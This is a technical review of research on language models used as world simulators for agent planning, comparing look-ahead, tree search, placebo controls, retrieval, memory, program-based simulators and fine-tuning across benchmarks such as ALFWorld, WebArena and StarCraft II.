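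Chae and colleagues then tested the effect on 200 whole tasks from the WebArena benchmark. Their agent solved 18.0% when the scorer was given only the candidate actions. It solved 17.5%, or one task fewer, with predictions from GPT-4o-mini prompted with two examples, and 22.0% with predictions from a fine-tuned Llama model.

Gu and colleagues found the opposite for prompting. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, ranking actions without predictions did only slightly better than acting directly and much worse than WebDreamer. The agents differed in several ways, including the simulator (GPT-4o versus GPT-4o-mini) and the page format (screenshots versus text), so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

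### A re-test with newer models

The most careful re-test so far is *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026). It ran a one-step planner like WebDreamer's in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a conventional planning program can compute the best action exactly. At each of 1,590 decisions, the planner chose among four actions: the best one, two others that would work, and one that was impossible, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. The same model predicted the outcomes and scored them.

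| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action chosen, no predictions (%) | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| With the model's own predictions | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own predictions, with success or failure corrected | 72.8 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| With the true outcomes | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Impossible actions predicted to succeed (%) | 86 | 25 | 27 |

The models' own predictions made almost no difference to single decisions, while true outcomes improved them by 8 to 11 points. Correcting only the predictions of whether each action would work produced part of the gain from true outcomes. Qwen and Gemma predicted most failures correctly, but this rarely changed their choice, because the impossible actions they identified were usually ones they already ranked last.

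The results were better over whole games. Qwen solved 74.6% of 134 games by acting directly, 81.3% by ranking its proposed actions, and 90.3% by ranking them with its own predictions. Chen and Chen attribute most of the gain from adding predictions to the reminders they gave the agent of what it had already seen. Gemma solved 77.6%, 70.9% and 76.9% respectively, so ranking actions with predictions did no better than acting directly.

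### What each method needs from the simulator

These methods can tolerate different errors.

| Method | What the simulator must get right | An error that does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead when every action works | Which outcome is best | Any detail that doesn't change the ranking |
| One-step look-ahead when some actions may fail | Which outcome is best, and which actions fail | Details of a successful action that don't change the ranking |
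| Tree search | Every fact that affects later moves or rewards | A fact that no later move or reward depends on |

At minimum, predictions must let the planner rank candidates correctly, and even a true prediction can fail to help with that. Chae and colleagues examined 50 faulty predictions from their fine-tuned simulator. In 24% of them, the description was correct but too vague, such as a "comprehensive layout" of order functions. If every candidate gets a description like that, the scorer has no basis for ranking them.

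Gu and colleagues tested ranking directly on 141 situations from web tasks, each with one correct action and one or more wrong ones. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the correct action ranked first in 81% of them. Counting ties as correct inflates this figure, since ties are likely when each individual score can take only three values. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model also scored 81%, but WebDreamer solved fewer tasks with it than with GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

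Detecting failure matters most when the agent proposes actions that may be impossible, as language-model agents often do. Llama 3.1 8B predicted success for 95% of attempts to move an object the agent wasn't holding.

Tree search needs the most accurate predictions because it builds each one on the last, and it also needs an accurate judge to score them. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested the effect of the judge's accuracy on database queries and school mathematics, using artificial judges whose accuracy they could set. With judges up to 80% accurate, tree search did worse than generating several complete answers and picking the highest-scoring one. It did better only at about 90%. When GPT-4 Turbo compared a correct program with a wrong one, it picked the correct one 94% of the time in mathematics but only about 76% of the time for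 database queries. These judges scored programs, not predicted states, so the 90% threshold may not apply to web pages or games.

### The cost of look-ahead

Suppose an agent considers 5 candidate actions, looks 3 steps ahead and samples 3 possible futures for each candidate. That makes 15 imagined futures, and each needs 3 predictions, 2 imagined follow-up actions and 1 score. Counting one call to propose the candidates, the total is:

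1 + (5 × 3 × 3) + (5 × 3 × 2) + (5 × 3) = 91 calls

Acting directly takes one call per action, so a task of five actions would take 5 calls, compared with 455 for planning. The table gives the number of calls per real action under some other settings.

| Method | Propose | Predict | Imagine next actions | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank 5 actions without predictions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
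| One step ahead, 1 sample | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| One step ahead, 3 samples | 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 31 |
| Three steps ahead, 3 samples | 1 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 91 |
| Full tree: 5 actions at every step, 3 steps | 1 | 465 | 30 | 125 | 621 |

The full tree contains 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 imagined actions, assuming the agent predicts each result three times and keeps the most common answer.

Waiting time grows much more slowly than the number of calls, because an agent can run calls for different candidates at the same time. A one-step look-ahead needs only three sequential rounds of calls: propose, predict and score. A three-step look-ahead needs seven. This is consistent with WebDreamer taking only two to three times as long per task as the reactive agent. Every call still costs money, and each prediction may require the model to read a whole page.

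Look-ahead also has to be compared with other ways to spend the same money. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) did this for *Tree of Thoughts*, a related method that searches over partial solutions, on a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. One search cost about as much as 150 ordinary attempts. The search solved 74% of the puzzles, while making 150 attempts and checking each answer with a program solved 70%. Repeated attempts need a reliable checker and a task that the model can retry without consequences, so they wouldn't work for placing an order.

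*Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) describes using a language model to write a simulator for the same puzzle as a program. Tree of Thoughts calls the model up to 60 times per puzzle, but here a few exchanges with a model, and some hints from a person, were enough to produce code that listed the possible moves and recognised a solution. An ordinary search using that code solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles in a set of 1,362 and correctly found no solution to the other. The whole set took less than 7 seconds, about as long as a single GPT-4 call. This puzzle's rules fit in a few lines of code, but the rules of a website rarely do.

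## Whether the predicted outcomes improve decisions

An agent that consults a simulator makes extra model calls and reads extra text, and either could improve its choices even if the simulator's forecasts were worthless. To find out what the forecasts add, researchers have to compare the simulator with a control that gives the agent extra calls or text but no predictions.

### A second look at each order

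Zhang and colleagues made part of this comparison in StarCraft II. Their agent, StarWM-Agent, has a loop of three steps, called generate, simulate and refine:

1. A language model, the policy, reads the current observation and proposes orders.
2. The simulator predicts what the player will see 5 seconds after those orders.
3. The policy reads the observation, its own proposal and the forecast, then keeps the orders or changes them.

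WebDreamer ranks several candidate actions, but this agent simulates only one proposal. The forecast can show that the proposal would turn out badly, but the policy still has to generate a better action.

Zhang and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the opponent was the game's built-in player at VeryHard, the hardest level at which it doesn't cheat. In one setting, the policy reconsidered its proposal without a forecast. The zero-shot simulator was another copy of Qwen3-8B, also without further training, and the trained simulator was StarWM, which had learned from recorded games.

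| | Acting directly | Second look only | With zero-shot simulator | With trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, % | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Game time with no room for new units, % (lower is better) | 58.7 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Collected resources spent, % | 32.8 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 82.9 |
| Value of enemy army destroyed, as % of own army lost | 12.3 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Orders the game could carry out, % | 25.3 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 82.1 |

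At 20 matches per setting, the number used in the main experiments, these win rates amount to 0, 1, 2 and 4 wins. The difference between one win and two is no evidence of a real difference. The difference between one and four is weak evidence, because if the trained simulator had no effect, the setting that used it would still get at least four of the five wins about 17% of the time.

The other measures are more informative, since each match contains many decisions. The second look produced most of the improvement in them, including 93% of the total fall in blocked time and 87% of the total rise in spending. Adding the zero-shot simulator made both slightly worse and raised the other two by less than a point. This is unsurprising, since that simulator forecast minerals no better than a copy of the current count. The trained simulator improved all four measures, most clearly the value of enemy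 units destroyed.

The second call may have helped so much because Zhang and colleagues ran every match with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which left the policy no other chance to reconsider. A policy that reasons before its first answer might gain less from a second call, and the experiment can't show how much forecasts would add for such a policy.

The complete loop seems to help. With the larger Qwen3-32B as the policy, the agent won 13 of 60 matches across three difficulty levels when it acted directly and 28 of 60 when it used the trained simulator. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the larger policy wasn't tested in a second-look setting, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the forecasts.

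The loop is also slow. The smaller policy took 2.0 seconds per decision when it acted directly and 11.6 seconds with the full loop. Zhang and colleagues paused the game while the agent was choosing an action. In a game that kept running, a 5-second forecast would be out of date before the agent could use it. Summarising the last three observations before acting, instead of simulating, also helped a little. An agent that did this took 6.3 seconds and won two matches, as many as the agent with the zero-shot simulator.

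### Forecasts against placebos

Chen and Chen tested how the text beside each candidate action affects their household planner's choices. They kept the planner the same and replaced the forecasts with other kinds of text. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind changed the share of decisions in which the planner chose the best action.

| Text beside each candidate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
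|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Statement of what the action is for | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own forecast | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own forecasts, shuffled among the candidates | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True outcomes, shuffled among the candidates | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |

Shuffling the text so that outcomes were attached to the wrong actions hurt performance, so the scores do depend on the outcome text. The models' own forecasts mostly failed because they came from the same model as the scores and contained little information the scorer didn't already have.

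Forecasts from a better-informed model did help. When Llama scored actions using Qwen's forecasts, its accuracy rose by 5.0 points. But Llama's forecasts lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points, because Llama usually predicted that impossible actions would succeed.

Over whole games, adding text with no prediction in it also helped. Qwen solved 12 more of the 134 games when it ranked actions with its own forecasts than when it ranked bare actions. The gain was 10 games with the true outcomes, 8 with text that only repeated what the agent had last seen at the place each action led to, and 7 with text that stated the purpose of each action.

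So a reminder that contained no prediction gave two thirds of the benefit of a forecast. But the forecasts also contained some useful information. When the agent followed a forecast that put the target object in a location it hadn't visited, the object was there 32% of the time. An agent without forecasts found the object on 16% of its first visits to a location.

### Agents with an exact simulator

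If poor forecasts were the only problem, an agent with a perfect simulator should do much better. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested this with nine models that can read images. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

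The simulator ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment's current state, so its forecasts were exact. At each turn, the agent could either simulate an action or carry it out for real. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Model | Solved without simulator, % | Solved with simulator, % | Tasks in which the agent used it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
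| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | over 99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and two improved by a point or two. The usage rates are consistent with a total of 684 tasks, so a difference of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that access to exact forecasts didn't help and probably hurt a few models.

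Many agents rarely used the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in one of 300 navigation tasks. But low use can't fully explain the poor results, since Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and its score fell by 8 points. Results fell further when Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate every action before taking it.

GPT-4o sorted the cases by what went wrong. In these interactive tasks, the common problems were repeating the same actions and replanning without making progress. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, though hard tasks may cause both.

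Some features of the test may have limited how much the simulator could help. In Qian and colleagues' published algorithm, a simulated turn counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer turns left to act. Each simulation also starts from the real current state, so the agent can't continue from an imagined one. In Sokoban, a push can look harmless but make the puzzle unsolvable several moves later, which the next state alone won't reveal. A model can also predict many single moves on a grid without a simulator.

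Even so, the experiment separates the accuracy of forecasts from their usefulness to agents, which most studies mix together. Because the forecasts were correct, any failure to benefit came from how the agents used them or from how little information one correct step provided.

### Checking one purchase before making it

A simulator need not guide every move. The survey by Li and colleagues orders its more limited uses by how strongly they intervene. As a gate, the simulator accepts or rejects a single action. As a ranker, it chooses among several, and as a corrector, it sends weak actions back with reasons so the agent can propose new ones.

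In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested using a simulator to check purchases in WebShop, where buying a product ends the task and can't be undone. Before the agent bought a product, the simulator predicted whether the purchase would solve the task. The agent bought the product only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved under different limits on the number of checks.

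| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven agents tested did better with checks than without, at every limit, but most gains were small. GPT-4o's scores fit 32 and 40 successes in 109 tasks, a difference that chance alone could produce. GPT-4 Turbo's large gain is somewhat suspect because its percentages don't fit any single number of tasks. The settings may not have covered the same tasks.

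GPT-4o kept improving with more checks, up to the limit of 50, but most of the other agents did best with fewer. Li and colleagues think repeated checks change the agent's history and lead it to act in unfamiliar ways, which makes the simulator less reliable.

A short calculation shows why this check can tolerate a poor simulator. Let p be the chance that the product the agent wants to buy is right, a the chance that the simulator approves a right purchase, and b the chance that it approves a wrong one. Suppose that after each rejection the agent is as likely as before to pick a right product, and that it never runs out of turns. Then:

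chance of success = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The check multiplies the odds of success by a/b, where a is the share of right purchases the simulator approves and b is the share of wrong ones it approves. GPT-4o's odds rose from about 0.42 to 0.58, a factor of 1.4. A simulator that approved 70% of right purchases could therefore raise GPT-4o's success rate by 7 points even if it also approved 50% of wrong ones.

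The check works with such a weak simulator because the simulator's mistakes do little harm. If it approves a wrong product, the agent is no worse off than it would have been without the check, and if it rejects a right one, the agent loses some time but can usually come back to it. The agent also reads real pages throughout, so the simulator never has to generate search results, which was its main weakness in longer WebShop rollouts. These advantages disappear when delay is harmful, as in a strategy game, where rejecting the right defence for a few seconds could lose the base.

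Li and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on recorded shopping sessions and didn't test a prompted model in the same role. Their result shows that a limited check is useful, but not whether a zero-shot simulator would achieve a/b above 1.

### Early tests of verifying and searching

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, asked whether language models could judge plans. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the rules of 31 text games from the same collection as Wang and colleagues' simulator benchmark, and tested the models on three tasks.

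In *verification*, the model simulated the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a plan, after the real game ran any earlier steps. The model then had to predict the final score, whether the game was over and whether the player had won. Accuracy fell as the model simulated more of the plan. GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, especially in games that needed specialist knowledge, and the game's subject mattered more than the plan's length.

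But every plan in the test was correct, so a model that assumed every plan works would always have predicted the win correctly. In the terms of the purchase check, Yang and colleagues measured something like a but, as they acknowledge, not b. The usefulness of a check depends on the ratio of the two.

In *proposal*, the model suggested up to ten actions from about 800 possible actions. GPT-4o's suggestions usually included the action in the reference plan, but at a few key steps both models nearly always left it out. In *planning*, the model chose each action and also predicted its result. Success generally fell as the model handled more of the game, and some runs failed because the model's output was in the wrong format.

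In their tests with artificial judges, Chen and colleagues found that tree search needs a judge that is about 90% accurate. They tried to reach that level with real models by letting the judge see what happened when a program ran. On Spider, a set of database questions, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy as a judge from 67% to 90%. Tree search with this judge still answered only 66.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.0% for picking the best of several answers. With a perfect judge, tree search reached 76.2% and picking the best answer reached 71.0%. On a harder set of database questions, tree search with language-model judges took 263 to 405 seconds per question, while picking the best answer took 16 to 24 seconds.

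Searching longer also gives a faulty judge more chances to make mistakes. On 37 Spider questions, picking the best answer succeeded but repeated revision failed. In 15 of them, the agent wrote a correct query, then replaced it with a wrong one that the judge preferred.

The models in both studies are old, and newer ones would do better at all of these tasks. The relation between the judge's accuracy and the value of search is less likely to go out of date, because the artificial judges don't depend on any particular model.

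### Poor forecasts or poor use of them

The results may be weak because prompted simulators are too inaccurate to help, or because agents cannot make good use of a forecast even when it is right.

Experiments that replace predicted outcomes with true ones support the explanation based on accuracy. Chen and Chen's planner made better choices when given true outcomes, and so did GPT-4o in Chae and colleagues' web test. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang and colleagues tested the same Gemma 4 agent with no forecasts, unreliable forecasts and perfect forecasts. Its actions matched a teacher's less often with unreliable forecasts than with none, and more often with perfect ones.

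Qian and colleagues' results support the other explanation, since their agents gained nothing even with exact forecasts. So does a result from Chen and Chen's whole games, where Gemma solved the same number whether it acted directly or ranked its proposals using the true outcome of each.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from who decides how to use the forecasts. In Chen and Chen's planner, a program requests a predicted outcome and a score for every candidate, then picks the one with the highest score. Qian and colleagues let the agent decide when to simulate, what to try and when to stop. Forecast accuracy matters more when a program enforces the comparison, because an agent that manages its own simulations can fail to benefit from even perfect forecasts.

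Chen and Chen's single-decision results give a rough estimate of how much a more accurate simulator could help. Without forecasts, Qwen chose the best action 85.3% of the time. Giving it the true outcomes recovered 8.4 of the missing 14.7 points, or just over half, and no improvement to a one-step simulator could recover the rest. For Llama, the weaker model, true outcomes recovered 11.0 of 32.3 points, so about two thirds of the shortfall would remain even with a perfect one-step simulator. Some of the remaining errors come from poor scoring of outcomes, and others arise because the next observation alone doesn't always show which action is best.

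The two problems also need different remedies. One way to use forecasts better is to hide the doubtful ones. The agent in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* sees a forecast only if the simulator's average confidence in its words, measured by the probability assigned to each, is above a threshold. This removes low-confidence forecasts, but a simulator can be confidently wrong, for example when it writes a standard success message for an impossible action.

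Before working on a better simulator, a developer can run the agent in a test copy of the environment and give it the true outcomes instead of predicted ones. If the agent's choices don't improve, the simulator's accuracy isn't what limits them. If they do, the gain is an estimate of the most that better predictions could help that agent.

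## Making the simulator more accurate

If an agent makes better choices when given true outcomes but not when given its own forecasts, a more accurate simulator is worth some effort. The easiest remedies change the prompt's contents. Others replace the model's predictions with a program or train the model on recorded transitions. Some methods that look like prompting also involve training.

### Retrieving the manual

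A model's training data can't include a menu change made after training, but the software's documentation may describe it. *R-WoM*, the retrieval-augmented simulator for computer and web tasks, searches a library of tutorials for those relevant to the agent's goal and puts the best matches in the simulator's prompt. It uses ordinary models with no further training.

Searching with the user's request as written can return the wrong tutorial. For example, "fork chatgpt" may bring up general guides to copying code repositories when the user needs the steps for one site. *R-WoM* therefore has a language model rewrite the request before the search and reorder the results afterward. With both steps, the right tutorial was among the top five results more than 85% of the time on one benchmark and more than 90% on the other.

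In one task, a tutorial can help the agent paste a screenshot into a document at the cursor's position. Without the tutorial, the agent loses the cursor's place and gets stuck. The tutorial describes an "Insert Image" command that leaves the cursor where it is.

The table gives the percentage solved of 87 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 113 web tasks from WebArena, averaged over three runs. Each cell lists the desktop result first, then the web result.

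| Model | Agent alone | Tutorials given to the agent | Look-ahead without tutorials (WebDreamer) | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4 / 21.8 | 30.8 / 22.4 | 28.4 / 24.5 | 37.5 / 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 / 27.7 | 22.2 / 30.7 | 23.5 / 29.8 | 26.0 / 33.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5 / 28.9 | 27.8 / 32.8 | 31.2 / 31.9 | 38.5 / 34.6 |

R-WoM came first in every comparison, but it beat the second-best method by only two to seven points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the margin was about six extra desktop tasks and two extra web tasks.

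Only part of the gain can be credited to the tutorials, because R-WoM also simulates and scores differently from WebDreamer. It writes out a whole imagined future in one stretch of reasoning, and it ranks the candidate futures against each other, whereas WebDreamer scores each one separately. The best evidence that the tutorials help is that success rose further when people picked the right tutorial for each task by hand.

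The method also needs existing tutorials. The 87 desktop tasks were those, out of 361, for which the researchers found some. For tasks without tutorials, they had a model write about 1,300 guides from 2,000 recorded sessions on other tasks. With these guides, R-WoM's success rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher than the agent's alone for each of three Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain was identical to two decimal places for all three, which is a strange coincidence for separate experiments.

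These results measure completed tasks. They don't show how much more often the simulator predicts the next screen correctly when it has a tutorial.

### Keeping notes from experience

Documentation rarely covers everything, and some environments have none, but an agent that has been working for a while has a record of what its actions did. WorldEvolver, from Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, puts that record into the simulator's prompt without changing the weights of either the simulator or the agent. Its memory starts empty and has two parts.

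The first part stores every real transition. Before each prediction, the system retrieves the five past transitions whose actions are worded most like the new one. It scores similarity by dividing the number of distinct words two actions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1" and "take soapbottle 1 from bin 1" share four of six words, so they score 0.67. This explains the wrongly predicted pickup from the bin described earlier, since the score measures similar wording and not whether the action was possible.

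The second part stores rules. After each action, a language model turns the prediction and the real result into short facts, such as "fridge 1 is open". If the two sets of facts differ, the model writes a general rule meant to prevent the mistake. Each rule starts with a score of 1. Later results that support or contradict the rule raise or lower its score by 1/n, where n is the number of rules. Rules with a score of zero or less drop out of the prompt. With 50 rules, a wrong rule would need 50 more contradictions than confirmations to drop out, so bad rules may last a long time.

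Here is the effect on exact next-step accuracy for Gemma 4 26B, in percent:

| Prompt contains | ALFWorld (household) | ScienceWorld (science) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Rules only | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Past transitions only | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Both | 52.9 | 51.6 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the past transitions. With five retrieved transitions instead of one, this Gemma model's accuracy on science tasks rose from 16% to 50%. Once it had the transitions, the rules added 17 points on those tasks, but they added less than one point for Qwen3.5-9B.

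WorldEvolver uses few-shot prompting with examples from the environment being simulated, so it replaces a zero-shot simulator more than it improves one. Its accuracy depends on how much experience the agent has collected. Clearing the memory before each session, which produced the scores reported earlier, lowered accuracy by 9 points on household tasks and 31 points on science tasks. Accuracy on household tasks depended mostly on information from earlier in the same session, while accuracy on science tasks depended on examples from other experiments. The method adds little time, taking about 1.5 seconds per prediction compared with 1.1.

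Planning improved far less than prediction. The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts, first without a simulator and then with WorldEvolver. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways to prompt the agent. ReflAct also asks it to compare its situation with its goal before it acts.

| Agent | ALFWorld, 134 tasks | ScienceWorld, 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, ReAct | 23.9 → 26.1 | 44.4 → 52.2 |
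| Gemma 4 26B, ReflAct | 26.1 → 27.6 | 42.2 → 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.3 → 50.7 | 65.6 → 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.0 → 47.0 | 60.0 → 63.3 |

The largest gain was seven tasks out of 90, on the science tasks. GPT-5.4-mini did better in two settings and worse in two, and none of its differences is large enough to rule out chance. Clearing the memory before each task made the simulator much less accurate but lowered Gemma's planning success by only 0.5 to 1.1 points.

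Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct afterwards. Gemma also changed its planned action only 5% to 17% of the time after seeing a forecast, depending on the tasks and the prompting style. It saw only forecasts that the simulator had written with almost complete confidence, meaning an average word probability of at least 0.9999. This filter can't be used with some commercial models because they don't report these probabilities.

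Some kinds of foresight can also hurt performance. With the ReflAct prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's success on household tasks fell from 50.0% to 30.6% when another untrained method let the simulator imagine up to five steps ahead.

### Writing the simulator as a program

Retrieved rules and examples still leave the language model to work out each result. The alternative is to have the model write the rules down once as a program, and let a computer run it for every prediction. For the depot example, part of the program could be:

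```
def ore_after(ore, order, seconds):
    if order == "depot" and ore >= 100:
        ore = ore - 100
    return ore + 10 * seconds
```

With 120 ore, a depot order and 5 seconds, this program returns 70, and it returns the same answer every time it gets the same inputs. Because it keeps the total in a variable, it is as reliable on the two-hundredth order as on the first. It also can't include the income on one call and omit it on another, and anything it doesn't change stays as it was. This removes the errors in arithmetic and bookkeeping that make up a large part of the failures in earlier sections.

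In EnvSimBench, the general-purpose models got most state-changing calls wrong even with each tool's code in the prompt. Running that code gives the correct new state, apart from clock times, because the benchmark's answers were made that way. Liu and colleagues describe the task as closer to executing a program than to modelling language, and if so, it makes sense to run the code rather than have a model predict the result.

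The program's rules can still be wrong. If the game's makers raise the price of a depot to 110, the program above will overstate the ore by 10 after one depot and by 30 after three. If the program has no rule for income, every forecast will be too low. The program also makes the same mistakes on every run, so averaging several runs doesn't help. But these errors are much easier to find and fix than a language model's. A few recorded transitions will reveal the wrong price, and a person can correct it for every later forecast by editing one line.

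That suggests a loop in which the model writes the program, a computer tests it on recorded transitions, and the model revises it where its predictions are wrong. In *WorldCoder*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built such an agent. It wrote a Python program to explain its observations and planned with that program, and on grid-based puzzles it learned from fewer interactions than deep reinforcement learning needed. Zhang and colleagues list a later system, WALL-E 2.0 (2025), that builds symbolic knowledge of transitions for planning. The clearest result still comes from the number puzzle that Katz and colleagues describe, where a short program written with a model's help let an ordinary search solve every solvable puzzle.

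These are small worlds with rules that fit in a few pages. EnvScaler, the automated pipeline that produced the EnvSimBench environments, shows that programs can also imitate business software, such as software for keeping a fund manager's records. But EnvScaler invents its environments, so it only has to produce a program that works. Planning in an existing system requires a program that matches it, including its undocumented checks and side effects, which is considerably harder.

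Some environments can't be reduced to a program, because no short set of rules gives the results of a web search or the next move of a human opponent. The accuracy of a program that stores the state also depends on whatever supplies its events, as the falling scores in the *World Agent* story tests showed.

A program and a language model can each simulate part of an environment. In a strategy game, the program could track ore, build times and supply, and the language model could guess how a battle will go. The program can handle any action whose outcome it predicts correctly in a hundred out of a hundred recorded transitions.

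### Training on recorded transitions

Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy more than prompting does. StarWM's error on minerals, for example, was less than half that of the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires recorded transitions, often from tens of thousands of sessions.

*From Word to World* reports the broadest test. Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4o acting in four environments, used an existing dataset for a fifth, and trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict the environment's response to each action. The table shows the percentage of responses predicted exactly by the best of their seven prompted models, given three examples, and by the trained Qwen2.5-7B.

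| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained 7B model | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 77.0 | 99.9 | 40,000 sessions |
| SciWorld (science) | 73.1 | 98.6 | 40,000 sessions |
| TextWorld (text adventure) | 49.1 | 70.6 | 40,000 sessions |
| WebShop (web shopping) | 66.1 | 79.1 | 70,000 sessions |
| StableToolBench (online tools) | 0 | 48.9 | 160,000 single calls |

On the online tools, the trained model's replies matched the real ones about half the time. They overlapped with the real replies by 79% on average, so many of the replies that didn't match were probably partly right.

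The amount of data needed follows the same division. Accuracy on the household, science and text-adventure games levelled off at around 20,000 sessions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model was nearly as good as a larger one. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 sessions, and accuracy on the online tools was still improving at 160,000 examples. Larger models also helped on both.

When Li and colleagues changed the layout of the simulated homes or added new types of room, agents succeeded about as often in their simulators as in the real game.

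Unfamiliar behaviour by the agent was a bigger problem. A science simulator trained on 4,000 sessions by GPT-4o alone worked poorly for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that did things GPT-4o wouldn't. Plans that GPT-4o-mini made in this simulator succeeded in the real game only 0.49 times as often as its direct play. Training on the same number of sessions from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. For those four agents, the average ratio barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.79.

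A planner uses the simulator to predict the results of several candidate actions, most of which a capable agent would not take. A simulator trained only on a good agent's sessions has few examples of such actions to learn from. Training data for a planning simulator should therefore deliberately include poor choices and impossible commands.

### Memory on top of training

*MEMWM* fine-tunes its simulator on recorded transitions, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. The abstract stresses that the policy model stays frozen, but this applies only to the agent.

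The memory resembles WorldEvolver's rules, but the researchers build most of it in advance from the fine-tuned simulator's mistakes. They group similar failures, and a language model writes two notes for each group, one on what to predict and one on the error to avoid. For opening a fridge, the first note is to keep the fridge open and list what is inside, and the second is not to call it empty unless the text describes it that way. For the web shop, the memory consists of previously visited pages, with product codes, prices and options.

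The researchers tested the parts separately, which shows what each contributes. The figures are average success rates on six types of household task for a Qwen2.5-7B agent that uses each simulator to look ahead.

| Simulator | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49.1 |
| Fine-tuned, with notes retrieved during planning | 53.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without notes | 50.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with notes, none during planning | 54.4 |
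| Reinforcement learning with notes, and notes during planning | 57.0 |
| The same simulator with random notes during planning | 47.1 |
| The same simulator with irrelevant notes during planning | 44.0 |

Adding notes to the fine-tuned simulator raised the score by about 5 points without reinforcement learning. The full method raised it by 8, and the scores for each type of task suggest that this amounts to solving 76 of 134 tasks, compared with 68. Wrong notes gave worse results than no notes, so the gain comes from the notes' content and not just from a longer prompt.

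The paper's headline figure is much larger, a gain of up to 206% in the accuracy of predicted facts, but it comes from a single case. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.286 on household predictions, while two smaller models scored over 0.8. Reinforcement learning without notes had already raised its score to 0.848, and the notes brought it to 0.876.

Notes improved accuracy more on the web shop, where the same model's score rose from 0.664 to 0.799. This is probably because a stored page supplies product codes that no model could work out. The size of the gain depends on how the score weights the different parts of a page. For Qwen3-4B, the gain was 0.07 with the researchers' own weights and between 0.005 and 0.077 with other weights.

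### Training on software tools

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict tool calls like those in EnvSimBench. The 6,230 training examples came from environments outside the benchmark, though the same pipeline generated both sets of environments.

| Model | All 400 calls, Config Match % | Calls with 3 to 6 changes | Calls with 7 or more changes |
|---|---|---|---|
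| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.5 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 45.3 | 23.5 | 12 |
| Best general-purpose model overall (Qwen3.5-397B) | 42.3 | 17.0 | 24 |

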